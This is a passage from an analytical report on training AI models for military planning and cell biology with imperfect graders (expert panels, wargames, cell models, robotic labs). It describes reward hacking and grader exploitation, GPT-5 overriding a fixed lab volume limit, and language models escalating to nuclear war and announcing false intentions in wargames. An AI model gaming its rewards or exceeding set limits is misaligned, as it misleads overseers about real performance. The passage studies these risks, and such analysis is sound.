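Passing these checks should be required for a reward but not sufficient, since someone still has to judge whether a feasible plan is good. A plan that leaves every aircraft parked has no fuel shortages, missed deadlines or double assignments. A model rewarded only for avoiding such faults could learn to plan as little as possible, much as the simulated squad in the AGAMOTTO experiment earned points without fighting.

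### Four planners with the same checklist

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how consistently military planners do this. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in expert grading. The test covers mission analysis, in which a staff reads its orders and intelligence and states the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. It uses ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs to be written from these documents, or about 126 per crisis.

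Four planners with formal training in joint operations independently judged each of ten briefs on 19 requirements, so each planner gave 190 verdicts. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 (14%). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42, which is only moderate even though each requirement concerned a single point and came with written conditions for passing and failing. Officers who had to give a whole plan one overall grade might well agree less.

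When a majority of the planners agreed on a verdict, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, used as a model judge, gave the same verdict 78% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so only 65% of the time. Adding GPT-5.6 to the panel's four graders left the kappa almost unchanged, at 0.41. This result slightly overstates how well GPT-5.6 judges, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same sample to choose the model and its prompt. GPT-5.6 was about as reliable on requirements that called for inference as on those that called for copying a fact.

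It was least reliable on "critically detrimental" moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Its agreement with the planners' majority (kappa) was 0.21 on these, compared with 0.83 on slightly important points. Confusing wording was partly responsible, because a "pass" on these items meant the brief had made the mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 items that had been worded the other way round.

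The scoring formula has a similar weakness. A plan gains 9 for each critically important point, 5 for an important one and 2 for a slightly important one. It loses 5 for a detrimental move and 9 for a critically detrimental one. The total is divided by the points available for the positive items. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe a critically detrimental move as one that "partial credit must not offset". But their totals imply an average of about 720 positive points per crisis, so such a move lowers the score by only about 1.3 percentage points, and one extra critically important point cancels it. They also report the number of these moves separately, which would be more useful to a commander. Giving no reward to a plan with a critical mistake would fix the problem, but it would rely on the verdicts where the judge was weakest.

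### What the best models miss

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models, each limited to 3,000 words per brief. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly solved the hardest tier of FrontierMath, got 53%. Being very good at checkable mathematics clearly hasn't been enough to master this kind of work, though the two tests have different scales and nobody has measured how human staff would do on the briefs.

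Models in the main comparison satisfied 58% of the requirements that a single document answered outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that had to be inferred. They did better at listing required and prohibited actions than at working out what the commander would need to know before the next decision. At least 60% of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, a document named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5's brief cited the passage three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", an omission that a program checking only whether citations exist would have missed.

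Longer reasoning hardly helped. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting from low to high on five models, no score moved by more than 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1, and some scores fell. Among the models with reported reasoning amounts, the largest increase was at least a hundredfold. This weakens the idea, suggested by Ord's estimates, that a state could make up for a tight compute cap by letting its model reason for longer, though that may work for mathematics. Training could therefore be worth more to a state in planning than in fields where extra reasoning already helps.

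Without the word limit, the average score rose by about 0.1, and models that wrote longer briefs tended to score higher. A trainer using this rubric would need to keep the limit.

### What officers' grades would cost

If an officer needs 20 minutes to read and grade a plan, he or she can grade 24 in an eight-hour day, and 100 officers can grade 2,400. They would need a little over four days to produce 10,000 grades, and 417 working days, or more than a year and a half, to produce a million.

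Twenty minutes is a plausible time to grade a short tactical plan, since the DASH-3 staff took about 19 minutes to write one, but it is far too short for a campaign plan. If three officers grade each plan instead of one, to reduce the effect of their disagreements, grading a million plans takes 1,250 days.

| What the officers grade | Plans | Days for 100 officers |
|---|---|---|
| One hour's output from a fast DASH-2 tool | 6,000 | 2.5 |
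| A sample for training a reward model | 10,000 | 4.2 |
| A run as small as Yin and colleagues' | 61,000 | 25 |
| A run as long as R1-Zero's | 5.3 million | 2,208 |

Officers could grade every attempt in a small run if the ministry let its processors sit idle during the grading. Idle time doesn't count toward a compute cap. But if the run went wrong, the next one would produce new plans, and the officers would have to start again.

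Training a reward model on their grades avoids this. The officers grade 10,000 plans once, and the reward model then scores millions of others in any number of runs. If the officers grade eight plans for each of 1,250 problems, each problem yields 28 pairs, for a total of up to 35,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely beat guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The officers' grades would provide far more than that, although military plans are harder to judge and the pairs overlap.

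The state would still have to keep officers available during the training run, because a model can learn to exploit a reward model just as it exploits a medical rubric. A hundred officers can grade 300 new plans in an hour. If their grades start to fall while the reward model's scores keep rising, the state should stop the run.

### Doctrine in the grades

Officers learn what a good plan looks like from doctrine, the official principles for how a force plans and fights. *MA-Bench* explicitly takes its standard from the American manual on joint planning. A reward model trained on officers' grades would learn the same doctrine, including any errors in it. Adding more graders wouldn't remove those errors if they had all attended the same staff colleges. Their shared training might even make them agree more closely, which would make the grades look more trustworthy.

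A reward model trained on officers' grades would underrate unusual plans the most. In early 1940, several senior German officers thought it reckless to send the main armoured attack through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. Their grades would have taught the model to give the plan a low score, yet the attack led to the defeat of France within weeks. One famous success doesn't show that unorthodox plans are usually better, and doctrine probably prevents many more disasters than it causes. But a planning model trained with such a reward would tend to propose what the officers would have proposed anyway, only faster, and an enemy who had read the same manuals could predict its plans more easily.

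China's armed forces have their own doctrine, so American results may not carry over to them. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a paper on using language models to analyse military simulations, describes MilChat, a version of the Chinese company Alibaba's open model Qwen-7B-Chat further trained on military data. MilChat gives personnel standardised information about enemy equipment without an internet connection. Looking up equipment is much easier to check than planning, so MilChat doesn't show how far China's military has got with planning. It does suggest that a state can adapt a small open model for military reference work without stealing anything.

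### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Officers have less experience to draw on above the level of a single operation, because few have taken part in a major international crisis. Instead of relying on their judgment, a government could have models play out a crisis as a wargame and reward the winner.

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 such games at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute. On each turn, both leaders secretly chose an action from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be false. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

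Some of the games had a deadline, and this changed who won. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, even as its opponents took territory. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply, sometimes on the last turn, against opponents that had learned to predict restraint. The sample is small, and Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. But if the pattern is real, rewarding victory in training would teach patience or last-minute escalation depending on whether the game's designer set a deadline.

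The outcome also depended on the opponent. When Claude played itself, the leaders used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. A strategy that works against one simulated leader could be disastrous against another, and nobody knows which more closely resembles the real leader.

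The rules also produced a winner every time, even when a model launched an all-out nuclear war. A model trained on these results could learn that such a war is worth winning. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that the accident rule then escalated, so training would have credited it for a result it hadn't chosen.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. According to Payne's summary of earlier research, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline because of its training on human preferences, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, further training on victories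 in similar games might remove that restraint.

Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and doesn't propose them as a training reward. He argues that models could play thousands of games to test theories of deterrence if researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. Comparing models with human players can partly establish this, but the rest would require real outcomes, and no crisis between great powers has ever led to nuclear use. A wargame result is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what would really have happened.

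The Air Force faces the same difficulty in its own wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces. He suggested that AI might help by imitating individual commanders (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). The Air Force plans to use the same AI tools for both sides, though Niewood warned that adversaries may think differently. China is especially hard to imitate because it hasn't recently fought a major regional war that American analysts could study. If the simulated commanders come from a model trained largely on Western writing about strategy, a plan could win every game because the simulated enemy thinks like the person who wrote the plan.

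## Cell models as graders for biology

Biologists have an advantage over wargamers because they can check a simulated cell against a real one. But experiments are slow and expensive, and a training run needs many thousands of scores. Grading the reasoning instead is also hard because, according to *Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells* (2026), biological reasoning relies on scattered findings in the literature rather than fixed rules, so a program can rarely verify it the way it verifies code. A trainer could instead get the scores from a second model that predicts experimental results.

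The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, an American philanthropic organisation, tried this in 2025 with a small language model called rBio. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained the model to answer yes/no questions about knockdowns, in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene and measure the effect on the others. One question was whether knocking down the gene AARS in a certain line of laboratory cells would change the activity of the gene ATAD2B.

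### Turning a prediction into a reward

If an experiment has already answered a question, the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Otherwise, the reward is based on a probability from a cell model. For example, if the model gives a 70% chance that ATAD2B changes, the reward is 0.7 for "yes" and presumably 0.3 for "no".

The cell model in the main experiment was a tiny network with two layers and 64 hidden units. Istrate and colleagues fitted it to experiments in three of their four cell lines and used its predictions to grade answers about the fourth, so the reward still came from real experiments, but in other cells.

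They trained with the original form of GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. This removes the effect of the cell model's confidence, so a 51% prediction affects training as strongly as a 99% one, unless the attempts also differ in the smaller rewards that the team gave for formatting and for mentioning the genes. Suppose the cell model gives "yes" a 70% chance, and the language model answers "yes" three times and "no" once. The rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, and the mean is 0.6. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation, 0.173, gives +0.58 for each "yes" and −1.73 for the "no". A 99% chance would give the same results, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the differences. Without the division, the 99% prediction would affect training about two and a half times as strongly as the 70% one.

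### Comparison with training on experiments

Istrate and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, and tested it on PerturbQA, a set of questions whose answers come from real experiments. The F1 score in the table, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of real effects that a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right.

| Model | Real effects found | Non-effects recognised | F1 |
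|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53% | 52% | 0.23 |
| Trained on the cell model's predictions | 81% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Trained on experimental results | 83% | 94% | 0.75 |
| GEARS, a specialised predictor | 18% | 99.7% | 0.30 |
| SUMMER, the best earlier method | 63% | 97% | 0.70 |

Asking the two trained models to reason step by step raised their F1 scores to 0.71 and 0.79.

These rates imply that only about 14% of the questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would be right 86% of the time. The model trained on predictions was right about 89% of the time, and the one trained on experiments about 92%. When they answered "yes", they were right about 57% and 69% of the time, respectively.

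The training data for the model trained on experiments included other results from the cell lines in the test. In a fairer comparison, where neither model was trained on experiments from the tested line, their F1 scores were close, and the model trained on predictions found more of the real effects. With only a fifth of the data, the two kinds of training also scored about the same (0.59 and 0.58), and mixing them raised the score to 0.65. The two graders scored different questions, so the mixture may have helped partly by covering more of them.

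The results are encouraging for anyone with few experiments, but the comparison leaves out the cell model. If that small network would score as well on PerturbQA as the language model trained with it, the training only moved the network's knowledge into a model that can explain its answers in words. The margins of error come from five sets of answers by the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

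Training took about ten days on eight processors, or 1,920 hours of processor time. That is about 2% of the processor time DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

### A grader that is right 70% of the time

*Reasoning with cells*, Biohub's own account of rBio, acknowledges that training on uncertain rewards could produce an inaccurate model. The risk depends less on how often the grader is wrong than on whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

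Suppose a language model starts out right on 60% of 1,000 yes/no questions, and its grader is right on 70%. If the grader's 300 mistakes have no pattern, a model that always gives the true answer earns an average reward of 0.7, and one that always gives the false answer earns 0.3. Over about 21 questions, the always-true model's average advantage is twice the standard error. As long as the truth follows a pattern the model can learn, training on enough different questions can bring the model's accuracy close to 100%, well above the grader's own.

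Now suppose all 300 mistakes concern one kind of gene. Perhaps these genes respond to almost any disturbance in the cells used to train the grader, but not in the cells the questions are about. The model can learn to make the same mistakes. If it answers as the grader would, it gets a reward of 1.0 on every question. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on the other 700 questions but falls from 60% to zero on these 300.

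| | Mistakes without a pattern | Mistakes about one kind of gene |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Reward for always giving the true answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Highest reward the model can learn to earn | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Model's accuracy when it earns that reward | 100% | 70% |

The run with the worse outcome has the higher reward. Its overall accuracy also improves, from 60% to 70%, so comparing it with the untrained model would make the training look successful.

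Asking the model being trained the same question more often doesn't help in either case, because the cell model makes the same mistake on that question every time. When the mistakes have no pattern, repetition can even do harm, because the model being trained may memorise the wrong answers.

### Do large cell models beat simple averages?

A large model trained on data from millions of cells may not give a state better predictions than a 64-unit network. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them large general-purpose ones, and found that they did not yet predict the effects of altering genes better than simple linear models did.

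One test used data from experiments in which biologists raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 gene pairs. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. A simple baseline added the two single-gene effects. For example, if one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit and another raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts an increase of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had larger errors than the baseline.

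Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict the cases in which the genes together do more or less than that sum. A sophisticated model ought to be most useful in these cases, but none of the seven was better at finding them than a baseline that predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models made the same prediction regardless of which genes the biologists had altered.

For single genes that a model had never seen altered, no deep-learning model's predictions were consistently more accurate than the average response to all the other alterations. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning predictor. *Systema* found that averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

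The main reply, as summarised in Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), is that the metrics are miscalibrated. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites several benchmarks with metrics on which large models do better, but describes the question as open. The objection has some merit, because an average gives the same prediction for every knockdown and so can have a low error while being useless for choosing between two of them. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result with several other metrics, and changing the metric doesn't explain why the models missed the surprising pairs.

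They also found that a linear model trained on knockdowns in one cell line predicted the effects of knockdowns in another better than any other method they tried, while training on undisturbed cells helped little. This supports the choice of grader for rBio, which was small but had been trained on knockdowns in other cell lines.

### A competition that rewarded exaggeration

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest called the Virtual Cell Challenge. In 2025, over 1,200 teams predicted how human stem cells would respond to gene knockdowns. The contest is an example of many people optimising against a grader of cell predictions.

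One of the three scores in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge measured the average error across all genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all entries did worse than a simple baseline on this score. The rules did not penalize doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams ignored this score and worked on the other two.

Another score measured whether the prediction for each knockdown was closer to the true result of that knockdown than to the results of others. Teams found they could raise this score by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose knocking down gene A changes two other genes by +3 and −3, and knocking down gene B changes them by 0 and +0.5. A model predicts +0.5 and −0.5 for A. The directions are right, but the prediction's total distance is 5 from the true result for A and only 1.5 from the result for B, so it scores badly. Multiplying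 the prediction by 20 gives +10 and −10, which is 14 from the result for A and 20.5 from the result for B. The prediction now counts as a match for A, although it is almost three times as far from the truth as before.

The third-placed team chose its scaling factor to raise this score. That wasn't cheating, and Arc points out that teams still needed real biological signal to reach the top. But reinforcement learning could find the same trick on its own.

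Arc added a prize for the best average rank on seven measures, and Altos Labs won it. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a competitor that used a method from 1970, led the contest for a while and finished 15th. By Turbine's account, that competitor's entry was also among the best on the broader set of measures.

### What changed in 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the second contest, in which the organisers ranked entries on six measures because a narrow score "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". They also made the task harder by asking teams to predict the effects of 300 knockdowns in cell lines for which Arc provided only measurements of undisturbed cells.

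The gene-sequencing company Illumina won the Arc virtual cell competition with a score of 0.44, against 0.33 for the runner-up, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The top five teams all started with the results of real experiments that knocked down the same genes in other cells, then adjusted those results for the new cells. Public data from one cell line covered 277 of the 300 genes. Xaira, which came third, had a model trained on over 37 million cells, but also combined the model's output with existing experiments.

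Arc's analysis found two systematic errors, according to DeepTech深科技. One was that the models had learned what cells have in common but not enough about how they differ. For the ten best models in the validation round, the predicted responses of different cell lines to the same knockdown had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured similarity was 0.55.

They also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown in that round significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500, so at most 9% of those predictions could be right. If the winning model graded rBio's questions in this form, the language model would learn to answer "yes" far too often. A stricter cutoff might remove many of the false predictions, but choosing it would require experiments.

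The most encouraging result came in December 2026 from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on data from 564 million cells. They had it predict only how a response would differ from the average, so that it couldn't do well by reproducing the average. Repeated experiments don't agree perfectly, which limits how much signal any model can capture. Across 32 tests, CellGemma captured 49% of the signal within that limit, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

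The developers made this comparison themselves, but they also used the model to pick compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells more visible to an immune therapy. In the laboratory, some of the compounds worked, though the effects varied between cell lines. Wrong predictions do less harm in choosing candidates for an experiment than in grading, because the experiment exposes them, whereas training reinforces them.

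Improving the models may also require better measurements. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, reports that measurement noise limits what such models can learn, based on a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. These experiments measure RNA, and many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell.

### What a state could build from public data

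A state wouldn't need a large company's private data to make a reasonable grader. The runner-up in 2026 was a team of two independent researchers who combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. They spent much of their effort making results from different laboratories comparable.

It is less clear that the state should use such a grader for training. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that current models add little to what a scientist would learn by looking up the same measurement in another cell line. If so, the state could skip the training and let its stolen model look up those measurements. Training would be more useful if the cell model could predict how an untested kind of cell differs from the tested ones, but the 2026 entries were weakest at this.

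If the state did train on a cell model, it would need some real experiments to look for systematic errors. One knockdown experiment measures thousands of genes, so a few dozen could test many of the grader's predictions. The experiments would have to include the kinds of cell the state cared about. One of the three cell lines in the 2026 final came from a brain tumour. A typical knockdown changed 102 genes in that line, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two, and the entries did markedly worse on it. Checking a grader only on the other two lines would not have revealed this weakness.

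## Laboratory experiments as graders

Running the experiment is the most trustworthy way to score a prediction about cells. Robots have made this faster. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston.

The project aimed to make one test protein at the lowest possible cost per gram. It used cell-free protein synthesis, which adds DNA to protein-making machinery taken from cells instead of using living cells. The protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much each reaction has produced without human judgment.

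### Six rounds in six months

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote recipes and robots mixed them in plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes. The robots measured the results, and software sent the measurements back to GPT-5 before the next round.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
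|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Web access, analysis software, a paper on the previous record, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes for the six rounds, slightly more than the column adds up to, and about 36,000 for the whole project. A round took a month on average, but the last three took two months in total.

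The cost fell 40%, from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422, and the yield per litre rose 27%. The older figures come from another group's publication, so the results being compared come from different laboratories as well as different recipes.

GPT-5 may account for only part of the saving. The reported figures imply that a litre of the reaction mixture became about $393 cheaper, with only about $64 of this coming from the ingredients GPT-5 was mainly varying. The rest came from using less cell extract and DNA, whose amounts were normally fixed by the laboratory's standard procedure. GPT-5's recipes probably contributed more to the higher yield, though the better extract and DNA may also have helped.

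### Reading results without learning from them

GPT-5 read the results from a data file before designing the next plates, and Smith and colleagues report no change to its weights. This was in-context learning, not reinforcement learning. Without the file, the model is no better at designing experiments than it was before.

The project therefore can't show that training on laboratory results works, but it does show that a state might get useful work out of a stolen model and a robotic laboratory without any training. A cap on training computation wouldn't restrict that. Learning in context also needs far fewer results, because a model can act on one informative experiment, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour slightly with each batch of scores. However, what the model learns in context helps only with the one problem the file describes.

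It is hard to tell how much GPT-5 gained from reading its results, because the biggest improvement came in round 4, when it also got web access, new software, a paper describing the previous record and better materials.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of reading results, on which earlier studies had disagreed. It used records of CRISPR screens, in which biologists alter thousands of genes one at a time to find the "hits", the genes that affect something such as cell growth. A model chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, and the study ran the test both with and without showing the model which genes were hits after each round.

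The Chinese model GLM-5.1 found 4.00 times as many hits as random choice when it could see the results, and 3.65 times as many when it could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many with the results and 4.38 times as many without them. Seeing the results therefore added only 8 to 10%, and most of the models' success came from what they already knew. That knowledge may have included the answers, since the test screens were published before these models came out.

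### How fast a laboratory can score

Smith and colleagues write that the laboratory generated enough data for reinforcement learning, but whether that is true depends on the kind of run. Their 36,000 recipes in six months come to about 200 a day. The table shows how long a laboratory would need at that rate to score every attempt in several published runs.

| Training run | Attempts | Time at 200 scores a day |
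|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' experiments on transfer | 61,000 | 10 months |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.2 million | 16 years |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 73 years |

The claim is reasonable for a small run on one narrow task, but not for a run like the one NVIDIA reports for Nemotron. Even the rate of 200 a day is a high estimate, because it counts each recipe as a separate attempt, when GPT-5 designed a whole plate at a time. If a trainer gave each plate a single score, the six rounds would produce 480 rollouts.

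Money is less of a problem than time. At the previous record's price of $1,676 a litre, the ingredients for one of these tiny reactions cost about 3.4 cents, so testing a recipe four times costs about 13 cents. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero run cost about 4 cents per attempt in processor time. At four tests each, the ingredients for 1.2 million recipes would cost about $160,000, a trivial sum for a state, although plates, machines and staff would add to the bill.

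A state could buy more robots, but it couldn't shorten the reactions, which usually took 20 hours. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on that model, says each training step used 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 in all. The Ginkgo project's entire output would fill about nine such steps. (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on the successor models, gives a batch size twice as large.) NVIDIA also kept the model that generated attempts no more than one step behind the latest version, because a longer lag can reduce accuracy. A laboratory run with the same limit would have to take its steps more or less in order. With 4,096 attempts per step, 1.2 million attempts would take 293 steps. If each step took one day, the run would last almost ten months, even with unlimited robots.

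A trainer could use fewer, larger steps, or train on results from older versions of the model and accept some loss of accuracy. The processors would still be idle for most of the run, and the run's length would give rivals more time to notice what the state was doing.

### Noise and failed plates

Unlike a program checking a sum, a laboratory experiment can give different results when repeated. In the first Ginkgo plates, yields from copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40% of their average. After the staff improved the preparation, the typical variation fell to 17%.

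Suppose one recipe truly yields 10% more than another, and the laboratory tests each four times. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better recipe will come out ahead about 64% of the time when copies vary by 40%, and about 80% of the time when they vary by 17%. Retesting raises these odds, and Smith and colleagues retested their most promising recipes before announcing a winner. Rerunning a cell model doesn't offer this advantage, because the model produces the same errors each time.

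Differences between batches of materials cause another kind of error. Between the third and fourth rounds, the laboratory changed its DNA and its method of making cell extract, so a recipe from round 4 could score higher than one from round 3 without being any better. A trainer who compared scores across months would therefore reward recipes for being tested later. GRPO can cancel much of this error if every attempt in a group uses the same batch.

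Even an accurate measurement can be a poor proxy. Most of the testing used small wells because they are fast and cheap, but the record-low cost came from larger tubes, where reactions get more oxygen. Of the six best recipes Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in small wells. Some of those measurements were very noisy, but a model trained only on the small wells could easily have ranked a different recipe first.

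Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out, and the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as the experiment needed because some would fail this check. Only two of the 480 plates had basic faults. In one, a unit error left out nearly everything a reaction needs, and no well produced any protein. In training, such a plate would give 78 equal scores, and the model would learn nothing from it. In the other, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, and the wells held more liquid than the rules allowed. If overfilling had raised the yield, training would have reinforced it.

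The project was also a small test of model judges. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and results kept improving in the two rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues didn't settle whether the judge helped. A state would need better evidence than this to replace slow experiments with a model's opinion of the design.

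### Experiments that can't be reset

Unlike a software task, an experiment uses up its materials, and the next batch is never quite identical. Cell-free reactions are about as close to repeatable as biology experiments can be, because 78 recipes can start together on one plate and finish the next day. Experiments on whole plants or animals take much longer.

Ding and Feng (2026) simulated slow experiments in *SlowLab*. An AI agent had one year to find the best growing conditions for a greenhouse with four compartments. Each crop took 180 days, and stopping one early meant losing it, so the agent could finish about eight crops. It then recommended one set of conditions, which the researchers tested in weather the agent hadn't seen.

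Across 48 simulated sites, three low-cost language models earned an average of €28.02 to €29.62 per square metre. A standard grower's setting earned €29.34 without experiments, and a conventional optimisation program earned €33.62. The program had an unfair advantage because it started from the grower's setting, but it also improved more during the year. The language models planted in two waves, so measurements taken while a crop was growing never affected what they planted next. Stronger models might plan better, but they would still get only eight results a year. At one step per crop, the 293 steps of the earlier example would take over 140 years.

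### Replaying finished experiments

Training on old experiments avoids waiting for new ones. If a laboratory has already tested nearly every gene, the trainer can use its records to score whichever genes a model chooses, as often as needed. Edwards and colleagues at the drug company Genentech trained on 1,349 past screens this way and tested on 20 later ones.

They trained two kinds of model. Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, was trained to imitate GLM-5.1's choices and then trained with reinforcement learning using GRPO. AssayFormer, a specialised network, learned from the results of past screens before its own reinforcement learning.

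| Method | Hits found, as a multiple of random choice |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B before training | 2.65 |
| After imitating GLM-5.1 | 3.56 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 3.69 |
| AssayFormer before reinforcement learning | 3.83 |
| AssayFormer after reinforcement learning | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with no extra training | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

Reinforcement learning added little to the language model, which improved mostly by imitating a stronger one. AssayFormer gained much more from reinforcement learning. Its reward counted only the hits it found beyond those of a version that couldn't see the results, so training encouraged it to use those results. When Edwards and colleagues rewarded the total number of hits instead, it did worse.

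The best result came from combining the specialised network with a language model that had no further training. The language model used its general knowledge to make good first guesses, and the network took over once there were results to learn from. A state could do the same with a stolen model without training it. It would need records of past screens more than computing power, because AssayFormer kept improving as the number of screens grew, while making the network larger helped very little.

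Replay works only when the old experiments cover the choices a model might make. A screen can test most human genes, but the Ginkgo laboratory tried only a tiny fraction of the possible mixtures, so its records have no scores for the rest.

A model can also practise on simulated experiments. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights this way. The model received a claimed treatment effect, a table of results and a budget for further experiments, and a program checked its decision. On unseen tasks of this kind, its success rate rose from 58% after eight training updates to 65% after twelve. On a second kind of task, comparing methods, its success rate fell from 17% to 14%, a difference of only two attempts out of 64. Such practice can't teach a model new facts about living cells, though it may teach it to handle evidence more carefully.

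### When people do the laboratory work

Robots did nearly all the handling in the Ginkgo project. Many procedures still require work by hand, so the result depends on the person's skill as well as the quality of the advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) had completed a core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

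Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They designed this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core sequence. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

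The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. It also tested how well models assist people, not reinforcement learning, so it provides no evidence on what further training would add. But it does show that written tests can be a poor proxy for laboratory results. The models had done very well on written biology questions, some of them better than experts, yet the people using them did at most modestly better in the laboratory. Rewarding good written answers about experiments might raise written scores a great deal without improving the experiments much.

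Using people's results as the reward would be very slow. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, about 22,600 hours in total, and completed nine sequences. That is about 2,500 hours per completed sequence, including time spent on other tasks.

### Targets that don't need a theory

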